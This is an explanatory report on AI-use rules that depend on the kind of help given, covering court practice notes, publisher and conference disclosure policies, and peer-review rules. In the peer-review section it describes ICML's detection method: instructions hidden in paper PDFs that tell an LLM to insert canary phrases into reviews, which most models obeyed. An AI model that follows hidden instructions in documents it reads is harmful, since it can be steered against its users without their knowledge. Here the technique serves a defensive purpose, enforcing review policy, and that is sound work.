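# Rules That Depend on the Kind of AI Help, and Whether Their Categories Hold

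## Rules that depend on the kind of AI help, and how they can fail

Many institutions oversee the use of artificial intelligence (AI) through kind-based rules, whose demands depend on the kind of help the AI gives, such as correcting grammar or drafting text. Most of these rules distinguish administrative use from substantive use. Administrative use is help that the rule makers regard as not touching content, such as spelling, formatting or transcription, and each institution draws up its own list. Substantive use is help that creates or changes the content, reasoning or decision that other people will rely on. The rules usually place no demands on administrative use, but they may ban substantive use, require a person to check it, or require disclosure, meaning a statement that someone used AI, and how.

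Some scientific journals want authors to declare AI drafting but exempt software that only corrects grammar. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales bars the use of generative AI, which produces new text, images or sounds, to write witness evidence. The practice note, which appears as the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), exempts technology that "merely corrects spelling or grammar, provides transcription or translation". Under the European Union's AI Act, a system in a sensitive field such as hiring can escape the "high-risk" class if it only does preparatory work for an assessment; the recital at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists indexing and searching files as examples. A chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public-education group, divides the standard scale of driving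 automation into driver support features, during which the person at the wheel is driving, and automated driving features, during which that person is not. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code, an AI agent that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks for programmers, reads files freely in Manual mode but stops for a person's approval before running most commands.

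Rules like these work only if someone can identify a use of AI and its type, and ambient assistance makes that harder. Ambient assistance is AI help built into everyday software, such as a word processor that finishes sentences or a phone keyboard that swaps words. It is often on by default, so the user may not notice or choose each use. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, warned in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) that it may soon be difficult to tell when and how lawyers have used AI, because legal tools increasingly include it. Web search already presents this difficulty. The New South Wales court exempts search engines that return a list of websites but no personalised written answer, and it gives Google as its example. Google now often shows a generated answer above the list, so a single search can involve both exempt and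 non-exempt uses without the lawyer choosing either.

Rule makers have two main alternatives to rules based on the kind of help. An effect-based rule depends on what the AI changed in the result, whatever the tool or task. A responsibility-based rule makes a named person answerable for the result, however AI was used. The Civil Justice Council excludes what it calls "administrative uses" from its inquiry, but it proposed a responsibility-based rule for statements of case, the documents in which parties set out a claim or defence. Under this proposal, the court needs no further rule about AI if the document bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. If a lawyer uses AI to shorten an argument, a kind-based rule requires deciding whether shortening counts as editing or drafting. An effect-based rule requires deciding whether the argument lost or gained a point,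 and a responsibility-based rule requires only establishing whose name is on the document.

Some laws combine these approaches. The AI Act's exemption, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, first covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It then lists kinds of task, and a system qualifies by meeting any one item on the list. The lawmakers cared about a system's effect and used the kind of task as a sign of it.

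### Why rule makers sort by kind

The choice resembles an older one in legal theory, between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished them by when their content is decided. A rule's content is decided before people act, while a standard's is decided afterwards, when a judge or other official looks at what they did. A rule typically takes more work to write, because someone has to decide in advance which conduct to allow. But a standard takes more work to follow and apply, because each person has to guess what it requires and each official has to work that out again.

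Suppose that a rule takes *F* more hours to write than a standard, and that each later decision under the rule takes *s* fewer hours. The rule saves time overall once people have made more than *F*/*s* decisions. If a publisher's committee spends an extra 200 hours on clear categories, and the author of each manuscript then saves six minutes, the committee's extra time is recovered after 2,000 manuscripts. AI help with writing is now so common that a large publisher or a busy court will pass almost any plausible threshold.

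Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is. An author can follow "you need not declare spelling correction" more easily than "declare any material use of AI", which is likely to make cautious authors declare needlessly and careless ones declare nothing. A vague duty also falls hardest on people who rely on language tools, including authors with dyslexia and those writing in a second language, who may give up harmless help for fear of a later accusation. A clear exemption protects them and gives an editor who dislikes AI less room to treat two similar authors differently.

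Clear categories also spare readers needless declarations. If every spell-checked document carried an AI declaration, readers would stop looking at declarations. And once one institution has drafted its rules, others can adopt them with little work. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts the state Supreme Court's practice note, including future amendments, in one sentence. The NSW Government Gazette's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the Supreme Court's text, which has the same exemption for spelling, grammar, transcription and translation.

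The categories do not need to be perfect. A speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but few people conclude that officials should instead judge whether each driver's speed was reasonable. Officials who apply standards also make mistakes, which are harder to see because there is no list to check their decisions against. A single use that a kind-based rule misclassifies is therefore weak evidence against the rule. A critic has to show that such errors are frequent or serious, and that another kind of rule would lead to fewer of them.

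Kaplow separated when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, so both rules and standards can be crude or elaborate. Similarly, a requirement based on the effect of AI help can be a rule in his sense ("declare any change to a reported number"), and one based on the kind of help can be a standard if the kind is named vaguely enough. The New South Wales exemption is partly vague in this way. After listing spelling, transcription and formatting, it adds the condition that the technology "otherwise does not generate substantive content". A lawyer applying that condition has to guess, as under a standard, what a judge will later call substantive.

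### Four tests

The case for sorting by kind assumes that people can apply the categories cheaply and that the categories go with the harm often enough to be useful. Four questions test those assumptions:

1. Do different people sort the same use alike?
2. Can anyone check the answer?
3. Does the category track the harm?
4. Does it survive a change in the tools?

Researchers can measure agreement by giving many people the same description of a use and counting how often their labels match. The raw count overstates agreement when most uses get the same label. If two editors each call 80 per cent of uses administrative, they will agree on 68 per cent of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An observed agreement of 84 per cent is then only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Drafters can also change how they classify a use. An earlier version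 of the Land and Environment Court of NSW's note *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* defined generative AI to exclude software that makes chronologies from source documents. The version that took effect on 12 February 2025 listed chronologies among the permitted uses of generative AI. Lawyers may use AI for the task under either version, but under the later one they must also observe the limits on entering protected information.

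Checking is difficult because a finished text seldom shows how it was produced. An affidavit in the New South Wales court must state that generative AI did not generate or rephrase its content. A judge cannot tell from the page whether the statement is true, and a witness who never noticed an automatic rewrite will sign a false statement in good faith. The same court demands more of expert witnesses. An expert who gets permission to use generative AI must record how it was used, for example by keeping the prompts, and must annex the record to the report unless the court grants an exemption, as it may when the record is too bulky. Such records make it possible to check what kind of help AI gave, but they require work that few institutions would impose for every letter and manuscript.

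Whether a category tracks harm depends on which harm the rule makers had in mind. The harm may be an invented precedent in a legal argument, or the loss of the witness's own memory in a witness statement. In either document, a transcriber that drops the word "not" does more damage than most rewriting, even though transcription looks harmless. The driving scale has a related limit, which its makers acknowledge. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the role the system's design gives the person, whatever that person actually does. A driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, so the level is a good guide to who should be watching the road but isn't evidence that anyone is watching it.

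Tools also change faster than the documents that govern them. The practice note of February 2025 names Google Bard as an example of generative AI, although Google had renamed the product a year earlier. The outdated name has no legal effect, because the court called its examples non-exhaustive. Changes in what a tool does matter more. The split between reading files and running commands in Claude Code applies to Manual mode, but Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the usual starting mode on three of its subscription plans. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person. A company policy that relied on a person approving each command would now depend on a setting that its author may not know about.

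### One paragraph in five steps

A hypothetical witness statement shows how the tests apply to a single piece of writing. A motorist dictates a paragraph about a collision between a van and a bicycle, and software then works on it in five steps.

| Step | The paragraph | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated | "So I was, um, behind the van, maybe twenty metres, and it sort of slowed down and then the bike came out. I didn't see the brake lights, but I was mostly looking at the bike. He wasn't going that fast, I don't think." | |
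| Transcribed | "I was behind the van, maybe 20 metres, and it sort of slowed down and then the bike came out. I didn't see the brake lights, but I was mostly looking at the bike. He wasn't going that fast, I don't think." | The hesitation has gone. |
| Corrected | "I was behind the van, maybe 20 metres, and it slowed down and then the bike came out. I didn't see the brake lights, but I was mostly looking at the bike. I don't think the cyclist was going that fast." | "He" is now the cyclist, though the witness may have meant the van driver. |
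| Rephrased | "I was about 20 metres behind the van when it slowed and the bicycle came out. I did not see any brake lights, as I was mostly watching the bicycle. I do not think the cyclist was going fast." | "The brake lights" has become "any brake lights", a hint that they stayed dark. |
| Shortened | "I was 20 metres behind the van when it slowed and the bicycle came out. I saw no brake lights. The cyclist was not going fast." | The doubts have gone, and so has the reason the witness might have missed the lights. |
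| New closing sentence | "The van slowed without warning." | The witness never said this. |

The New South Wales court exempts grammar correction but forbids using generative AI to rephrase a witness's evidence. Drawing the line there prevents most of the damage, but it lets through the guess about "he", which passes as a grammar correction. A rule maker who worried only about new content would draw the line just before the closing sentence, by which time the edits have already made an unsure witness sound confident. A line before transcription would forbid everything, including help that hardly anyone objects to.

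The steps add up because a kind-based rule applies to each one separately. Suppose we could measure how far two versions differ in meaning, and a rule permitted any step that changed the meaning by no more than a small amount *e*. Five permitted steps could then change it by as much as 5*e*. The total can be smaller, since changes can cancel out or leave the meaning alone, but most of the changes to the motorist's paragraph make the case against the van driver firmer. Someone who compares each version only with the one before sees tidying, even though the last version gives different evidence from the recording.

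An effect-based rule requires that second comparison, which needs a recording and someone with time to listen to it. A responsibility-based rule leaves the matter to the motorist, who reads the final text and signs it. The motorist would probably strike out the closing sentence but might well not notice that the words about watching the bicycle were missing. Human helpers can do the same harm. Solicitors usually prepare witness statements in England and Wales, as the Civil Justice Council noted, and they have duties regarding them. A court can question a solicitor about why a doubt disappeared, but it will learn less from a correction feature that ran by default and kept no earlier version.

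### Counting the errors

This example uses invented numbers to show how such errors trade off. Of 1,000 uses of AI in documents, 100 change something that matters to the reader. Authors must declare drafting and rephrasing but need not declare correction and transcription.

| | Matters to the reader | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author must declare | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Exempt | 30 | 670 | 700 |

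The rule requires declarations for 230 harmless uses and none for 30 that matter. More than three-quarters of declarations therefore concern harmless uses, and 30 per cent of the important changes go undeclared. Those figures assume that everyone sorts correctly and tells the truth. If only half of the authors who should declare do so, in each column, readers learn of 35 important changes out of 100.

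Whether 230 needless declarations and 30 missed changes are tolerable depends on how many times worse a missed change is than a needless declaration, a ratio written here as *w*. With full compliance, the kind-based rule's total harm, measured in needless declarations, is 230 + 30*w*. Requiring authors to declare every use gives a total of 900, one for each harmless use, and requiring no disclosure gives 100*w*. The kind-based rule does the least harm of the three when *w* is between about 3.3 and 22, a wide range that helps explain why sensible committees choose it.

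Suppose the maker of a popular grammar checker adds rephrasing and turns it on by default, and authors still call it a grammar checker. The number of important changes among the 700 exempt uses rises from 30 to 90, so the rule now misses 90 of 160 important changes, or 56 per cent. Its total harm, counted in needless declarations, rises to 230 + 90*w*, compared with 840 for declaring everything and 160*w* for declaring nothing. The rule now does the least harm of the three only when *w* is between about 3.3 and 6.8. A committee that regards a missed change as ten times as bad as a needless declaration was right to adopt the rule, but after the update it would do better to require a declaration of every use.

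## Policy texts: how journals and conferences classify help with writing

Scholarly publishers and conferences have written some of the most detailed rules that depend on the kind of AI help. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for researchers who study language with computers, produced an early list for its 2023 conference, sorting AI help into six kinds. Authors did not have to disclose help with the language of their own text or suggestions from a predictive keyboard. They did have to point out where AI had written descriptions of well-known concepts, and the organisers discouraged papers in which a model supplied both the ideas and the text. Later lists also range from help with wording to help with ideas, but they differ on which kinds authors should disclose.

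### Nine kinds of help

STM, an association of scientific publishers, set up a group in 2024 to write a list of AI uses that the whole industry could adopt. Three of its members, Schoenenberger, McNeice and van Rossum, explained that publishers' guidelines had not kept pace with AI, so authors did not know what to declare. The final version, *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation*, came out in September 2025 and describes nine activities.

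| Activity | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the language | Spelling and grammar checkers; Microsoft 365's built-in editing tools | Generating text from prompts; summarising |
| Writing or drafting | Generating text from prompts; significantly expanding on or rewriting text; summarising another publication's arguments | Simple spelling and grammar checkers; summarising documents as part of the research |
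| Translating the manuscript | Running a draft through Google Translate or ChatGPT | Translating source documents for the research |
| Making illustrations | A picture of people farming in an ancient society | Pictures of real data, or pictures presented as results |
| Tidying reported data | Making data easier to read; formatting it | Charting data; changing data used in the research |
| Charting results | Graphs and tables of research data | Charts from traditional statistical software such as R; images with no basis in real data |
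| Tidying reported code | Making code more readable without altering what it does | Writing new code for the research; altering what code does |
| Gathering references | Finding articles related to the research | Formatting citations; inventing references; finding publications for use in the research |
| Presenting AI output as original data | Invented results that the author passes off as real | Charting real data; studying AI output as a research subject |

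STM left publishers to decide which of these activities to allow and which ones authors must declare. But it repeated two recommendations from its 2023 guidelines: authors need not disclose language improvements, and publishers should prohibit passing off AI output as original data.

For most authors, the important boundary is the one between improving the language and drafting, which is a matter of degree. STM counts a grammar tool as improving the language if it refines text "written primarily by humans", and counts using AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text" as drafting. It defines neither "primarily" nor "significantly", and it is unclear whether "significantly" applies to "rewrite" as well as to "expand on". That determines whether an author who has a chatbot lightly rephrase a paragraph has only improved the language or has drafted text with AI.

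Other boundaries depend on what the author does with the output. A summary of an earlier study counts as drafting if it goes into the manuscript, but is not classified if the author reads it for research. Searching for articles is similarly hard to classify, because an author may find a paper while planning an experiment and cite it a year later.

STM also declined to define AI, since people disagree about whether a traditional spell-checker or statistics program counts. In ambiguous cases, it recommends that publishers encourage authors to declare which tools they used and how. This is a sensible fallback, but it gives authors no category in the cases where they most need one.

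The September text differs in several places from STM's draft of 7 April 2025. The draft gave "predictive text in Microsoft Word" as an example of language improvement. The final version replaced it with Microsoft 365's built-in editing tools and no longer mentions predictive text. Accepting the software's ending to a half-typed sentence therefore has no clear category, although ACL had exempted that kind of help two years earlier. The draft also treated any request to "expand on text" as drafting. The final version requires the expansion to be significant, and adds rewriting. The final version also draws a clearer line for code, based on whether the AI changed what the code does, so this part of the classification depends on the effect of the help rather than its kind.

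The list of nine activities leaves out a common form of help, AI feedback on a paper. In January 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered authors such feedback before its submission deadline and provided it for about 4,500 papers. The organisers wanted the feedback to be "actionable" and "substantive". If it leads an author to drop a weak claim, the AI has changed the paper's content, but none of the nine activities took place because the author wrote every word.

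### A proposal based on effect

STM is also supporting a larger project that would base disclosure mainly on what the AI changed. In December 2025, the organisers of the World Conferences on Research Integrity began consulting on a global standard for disclosing AI use in research articles. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of consultation. In the first, researchers explained what they needed from a standard. In the second, which closed on 16 October 2026 according to STM's *AI disclosure in research*, they commented on a proposed threshold for disclosure and a list of tasks. The third will cover a draft named the "Vancouver Standard", after the city that hosted the 2026 conference.

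*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), the second-round text, would require authors to disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or has another substantive influence on the research or its reporting. The test is whether another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how the research was done or assess its reliability. Authors would also have to consider the cumulative effect of repeated uses, even when each seems minor. This requirement addresses the problem in the motorist's witness statement, where small edits added up.

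The proposal still relies partly on categories of AI help. It generally exempts minor uses that do not affect meaning, "such as spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing, or formatting". But polishing can affect meaning, and when it does, the list of examples conflicts with the condition that meaning stay the same. If the condition takes precedence, authors have to compare the polished text with the original before relying on the exemption.

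Weaver and colleagues considered a numerical threshold but rejected it because there is no clear way to calculate how much of a study AI influenced. They propose a standard in Kaplow's sense instead, and leave most of the judgment to each author. They accept that fields may apply it differently, since language editing may be substantive in philosophy and routine elsewhere. A journal that covers several fields could therefore receive two papers with the same edits, only one of which discloses them, and both authors could have applied the standard correctly.

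Once a use passes the threshold, authors would label it with one or more of 18 tasks, including idea generation, study design, data analysis, translation and editing. The labels organise the disclosure but do not determine whether it is required. Unlike STM's nine activities, they cover the research itself as well as the writing.

The consultation also asked whether every article should carry a statement about AI, even when the authors have nothing to disclose. At present, the absence of a statement may mean that the authors used no AI, considered their use minor, hid a substantive use or never thought about it. A compulsory statement would make authors think about the question, and those hiding a substantive use would have to make an explicitly false statement. It would not separate authors who used no AI from those who used it in ways they thought minor, because the proposed wording covers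 only AI use "that meets the threshold for disclosure".

Respondents also considered responsibility-based wording, such as a statement that the authors accept full responsibility for the article. Some thought this redundant, since authors already do so when they submit. Weaver and colleagues offered more informative examples, including a statement that a named author had re-run every analysis and checked the results against the raw data. A reader learns more from that than from a label such as "quantitative data analysis", but it takes longer to write, and some respondents found the burden excessive.

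### Three uses under five policies

Suppose an author uses a chatbot to correct a paper's grammar, rephrase a paragraph of the discussion and summarise five earlier studies for the related work section. The author checks the results and keeps them. What the author must disclose depends on the journal or conference they submit to.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to require disclosure of AI-assisted technologies "in the production of submitted work". The sentence that sets this requirement has no exception for help with grammar. Authors must describe the use in both the cover letter and the submitted work.

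Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, requires authors to declare AI tools that refine and edit a manuscript, but not basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, according to Enago's *Elsevier AI Guidelines*, an editing company's summary dated April 2026. Elsevier's *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content* requires a declaration to name the tool and state its purpose and the extent of the author's oversight. The table below gives the April position, which predates the new journal policies that Elsevier announced on 18 August 2026 in Zhang (2026), *Updated generative AI policies for journals*.

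Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship* (2026) describes the policies of Springer Nature and *Science* as of May 2026. It is a machine-compiled fact sheet, so it is weaker evidence than the publishers' own pages. It reports that Springer Nature's Nature Portfolio journals allow AI-assisted copy editing without a declaration. *Science*, which banned AI-generated text in January 2023 and relaxed the ban that November, requires authors to report the exact prompt and the version of the tool.

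The fifth policy, *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. It covers large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Every paper must have a section on AI use. In that section, authors must disclose AI use for some research tasks, and ICLR only recommends disclosing it for others.

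| Policy | Correcting grammar | Rephrasing a paragraph | Summarising related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Elsevier (April 2026) | Exempt if a basic check | Disclose | Disclose |
| Nature Portfolio (May 2026) | Exempt | Exempt if it counts as copy editing | Disclose |
| *Science* (May 2026) | Disclose, with prompt | Disclose, with prompt | Disclose, with prompt |
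| ICLR | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The policies disagree most about grammar and least about summaries. Two require authors to disclose grammar correction, one recommends disclosure, and two exempt it. If a Nature Portfolio journal rejects a paper and the author then submits it to *Science*, the author may need prompts they had no earlier reason to keep. Elsevier and Springer Nature both had employees in STM's group, but the two publishers may still treat a rephrased paragraph differently. STM had said it was not trying to harmonise their policies.

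Rule makers disagree even more sharply about translation. Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* groups it with spelling and grammar correction, as a limited tool that works on text a person has already written. ICLR puts translation on its compulsory list, beside formulating mathematical claims and interpreting results, but puts drafting parts of the paper only on its recommended list. Under ICLR's rules, an author who writes a paper in Portuguese and has AI translate it therefore has a stricter duty than one who has AI write the introduction. Authors who translate into a language they read poorly may not notice mistakes, which is a case for treating translation strictly. But that concern is about how well the author can check the output, and it also applies to an AI summary of papers the author hasn't read.

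Rules also change from one year to the next. The year before, ICLR had required authors to disclose any use of an LLM. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which studies the social effects of computing, has changed its rules more. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2026 conference banned LLM-generated text but allowed help with grammar and fluency if authors disclosed it. For 2027, authors may generate text if they disclose substantive uses and remain responsible for the work.

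Comparing policy texts can show contradictions and gaps like these, but not whether anyone follows the rules. Weaver and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which around a third of the researchers had never disclosed their use of AI when publishing. Some may have used it only in exempt ways, but it is impossible to tell how many from the policies alone.

### What disclosure is for

Part of the disagreement comes from different views about why readers need the information. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) raised this question about the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), which requires authors to disclose substantive AI use but, as Gasarch understood it, does not hold the disclosure against them. Gasarch listed four cases, from AI that tightened the prose to AI that supplied both the questions and the answers. Authors are already accountable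 in all four, and referees should look for errors in any paper. Gasarch could not see what anyone was supposed to do with a disclosure unless it changed how a referee checks the paper.

Readers of the post suggested some uses. One thought the conference might be collecting data for a future policy. Another skips most papers whose authors disclose only that they "have verified the proofs and take full responsibility", reasoning that if they did not take the time to write the paper, there is little reason to read it. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, asked why papers have acknowledgments or citations.

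These purposes call for different categories, so a single line between administrative and substantive use cannot serve all three equally well. If disclosure is meant to assign credit, an idea from a chatbot matters even when none of its wording survives. If it is meant to help referees find errors, a chatbot's summary of papers the author hasn't read may matter more than the idea. A reader who wants to avoid AI prose needs to know who wrote the sentences, which the other two purposes don't require.

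Detailed disclosure would let readers apply their own categories. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argued that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently make it compulsory, and that researchers should treat it as part of the research. For example, the essay discloses that Kretschmer used an OpenAI model to find and check facts, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the prose. Readers can use that statement whether they care about sources or prose. However, detailed disclosure requires authors to keep track of small uses as they work, which is hard with ambient assistance.

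### Polishing a review and forming a judgement

When AI helps a peer reviewer, the main concern is whether the reviewer still assesses the paper. Confidentiality also matters. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* describes submitted manuscripts as privileged communications from their authors, so uploading one to a chatbot can breach confidentiality even if the reviewer ignores the reply.

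ICML had two reviewing policies for its 2026 conference. Policy A prohibited LLMs, except for "inadvertent use" in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish the finished review, provided that the service did not train on their data and limited how long it kept the data. Reviewers could not ask the LLM to summarise the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred.

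The exception for inadvertent use excuses ambient assistance, such as an AI answer that appears in a reviewer's search results. This is fair to the reviewer, but it makes a breach depend on what the reviewer intended as well as on which tool was running.

The organisers based the choice of policies on two surveys of past reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, reported 150 replies from 1,100 people in the first and 74 from 500 in the second. About 40 per cent strongly preferred a ban on LLMs when reviewing, about 30 per cent strongly preferred to use them, and about 70 per cent said they were likely to use one to polish their text. About one person in seven replied, so these figures are only a rough guide to reviewers' opinions.

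Summarising was the next most popular use after the ones that Policy B allowed, but the organisers banned it because they wanted people to assess the papers. Deciding what belongs in a summary already involves some judgement about what matters in the paper. Yet a reviewer could get much the same summary by asking a series of permitted clarifying questions. Allowing polishing also made the policy harder to enforce, because detecting AI wording in a review no longer shows that the reviewer broke the rules.

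ICML's enforcement avoided this difficulty by checking only reviewers under Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they hid from human readers an instruction telling an LLM to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and copied the reply, the phrases would usually appear in the review. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

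ICML's organisers found 795 reviews by 506 people that broke Policy A. For each submission, ICML required the authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 had that role. The conference rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. It also deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews showed LLM use. The organisers first attributed the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers and corrected this on 26 March 2026.

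The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate under Policy A must have been higher. If half of all reviews had been under Policy A, for example, the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The true number of breaches was probably higher than 795, since the method was easy to defeat and was publicly known for almost all of the review period. It would also miss a reviewer who wrote an assessment alone and then had a chatbot polish it without giving the chatbot the paper.

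These figures are good evidence that some people broke a rule they had explicitly accepted. They don't show whether reviewers under Policy B kept to polishing, and Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. ICML could enforce a ban on LLM use, but it had no comparable test for whether a reviewer had used an LLM to polish a review or to judge the paper.

ICLR has a way to check that second line. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to generate or edit part of a review to also submit the assessment they first wrote without it, along with their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can compare the two versions, and they treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. An effect-based rule like this one needs the earlier version for comparison. A dishonest reviewer could still have an LLM write the supposed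 original, which ICLR forbids but may struggle to detect.

The *AI reviewing experiment* from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, describes a plan to log every exchange between consenting reviewers and an LLM. Some reviewers would receive minimal guidance and others more structured guidance, and senior reviewers would then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The logs could show whether reviewers go from asking for clarification to asking for an opinion. But volunteers who know about the logging may behave more carefully than other reviewers.

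### Testing the author's understanding

STOC's organisers worried instead that authors can now use AI to solve important problems in theoretical computer science without understanding the solutions. *Explaining the New Policies* sets out their response for 2027. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Each submission also needs a video in which an author explains the work.

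STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a 20 to 30 minute video covering the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs, with at least one author visible. The requirement applies however the authors used AI, even if a model found the proof. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides and organise the talk, but not to give the presentation.

STOC still distinguishes some kinds of AI help. Its call for papers requires authors to disclose substantive use but exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to the grammar or clarity of their own text. In the document explaining its policies, however, STOC expects everyone to "fully disclose" how they used AI tools, and suggests including a paragraph on AI methods even in papers that used none. An author who used a chatbot only to clarify some sentences could reasonably conclude that the call for papers doesn't require disclosure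 but the explanatory document does.

STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice the number in each of the previous two years. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the video talks would run for 555 to 833 hours in total, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members if one person watched each video. Reviewers do not have to watch them, and the organisers expect them to be most useful when someone suspects that the authors do not understand an AI-generated paper. But a reviewer may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, which could hurt nervous speakers who understand their work.

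The test also doesn't fully address the organisers' concern about speakers who "cannot answer basic questions about their paper", because a recorded talk includes no questions. An author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI model and present it convincingly. Some authors would come to understand the proof while rehearsing, which would serve STOC's purpose, but a reviewer would need a live conversation to distinguish them from those who had only learned the script.

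## Policy texts: how courts separate administrative from substantive use

Courts already have the live questioning that a recorded conference talk lacks. Lawyers cross-examine witnesses and experts, judges question lawyers about their arguments, and a lawyer who misleads a court risks a costs order, referral to a regulator or contempt proceedings. Anyone writing a court rule on AI therefore has to decide what it would add to these checks.

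In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council for England and Wales proposed declarations that depended on separating administrative from substantive use of AI. By October it had changed its approach, and its test for witnesses and experts was whether AI had generated or influenced the substance of their evidence. The Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* lists the working group behind both reports, which was led by two judges and included a representative from each of the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors.

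### What counted as administrative in February

The Civil Justice Council focused mainly on generative AI and set aside four "administrative uses": correcting spelling or grammar, transcribing speech, operating as accessibility software and helping with formatting. As in New South Wales, a closing condition limits the list to technology that "otherwise does not generate substantive content". Unlike the New South Wales list, the council's includes accessibility software and omits translation.

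That addition fits the list badly because "accessibility software" describes who needs a program without specifying what the program does. Some people can type only a few letters a minute and rely on software that predicts whole phrases. This software is on the list, but it may fail the condition at the end because it generates text.

The working group disagreed about whether rules should cover legal research software when the results end up in a written argument. Some research tools only find statutes and past cases, while others also write a paragraph explaining what the cases decided. A lawyer may use both functions in one search. Research is also a common way for AI to introduce invented cases into legal documents, so a rule that exempted it would fail to address the best-known harm.

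The group argued against declarations in lawyers' own documents. It warned that AI use was becoming hard to identify, and feared that any declaration going beyond professional responsibility would lead to more questions for the court and more delay. Yet its proposals for witnesses and experts still required someone to separate administrative uses from the rest.

### Lawyers' own documents

In February, the council proposed that statements of case need no AI declaration if they name a responsible lawyer. It extended this proposal to skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's case) and other advocacy documents, such as chronologies and lists of issues. Unlike a statement of case, a skeleton argument doesn't require a signed statement of truth, but the group still saw no need for an AI declaration, provided that it was clear who took professional responsibility.

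Because this rule was based on responsibility, the group did not have to settle its disagreement about research software. A lawyer who cites an invented case breaches existing duties, whether the case came from a chatbot, a research tool or a careless trainee. The rule also works for fully substantive use. The council described Garfield Law, a regulated firm whose AI platform produces simple court documents, including the particulars that set out a claim. The regulator let the firm operate on condition that named solicitors remained accountable.

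Under this rule, a judge cannot tell from the document which passages most need checking. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) partly addresses this problem in a passage that the council quoted. Under the guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly usually need not mention it, but judges may sometimes have to ask a lawyer to confirm that they have independently checked a chatbot's research. A judge can ask this without knowing what kind of tool the lawyer used.

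The council took a similarly relaxed view of the search for documents that each side must show the other. Courts have accepted software for this since a High Court decision in 2016. People test and validate the system, but it can then sort the full collection without further human involvement. A mistake could keep an important email from the other side, which would matter far more than most changes of wording. The council still saw no pressing need for a statement about AI, because parties seemed to be cooperating and it knew of no dispute that had required a court to intervene, though it admitted that its evidence was anecdotal. It based its decision on whether existing practice seemed to work, with little regard to whether the use was administrative.

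### The witness's own words

A witness statement should give the witness's evidence, even when a lawyer prepares it. Civil courts in England and Wales require the witness's own words where practicable. Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial cases among others. A lawyer in those courts may draft the statement but must not go beyond the record of what the witness said, and must sign a certificate.

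The Civil Justice Council proposed a declaration that AI had not been used "for the purposes of generating" the content of trial witness statements that lawyers help prepare in any civil court. It counted "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence" as generating content. Naming the responsible lawyer would be enough for statements used at earlier stages of a case.

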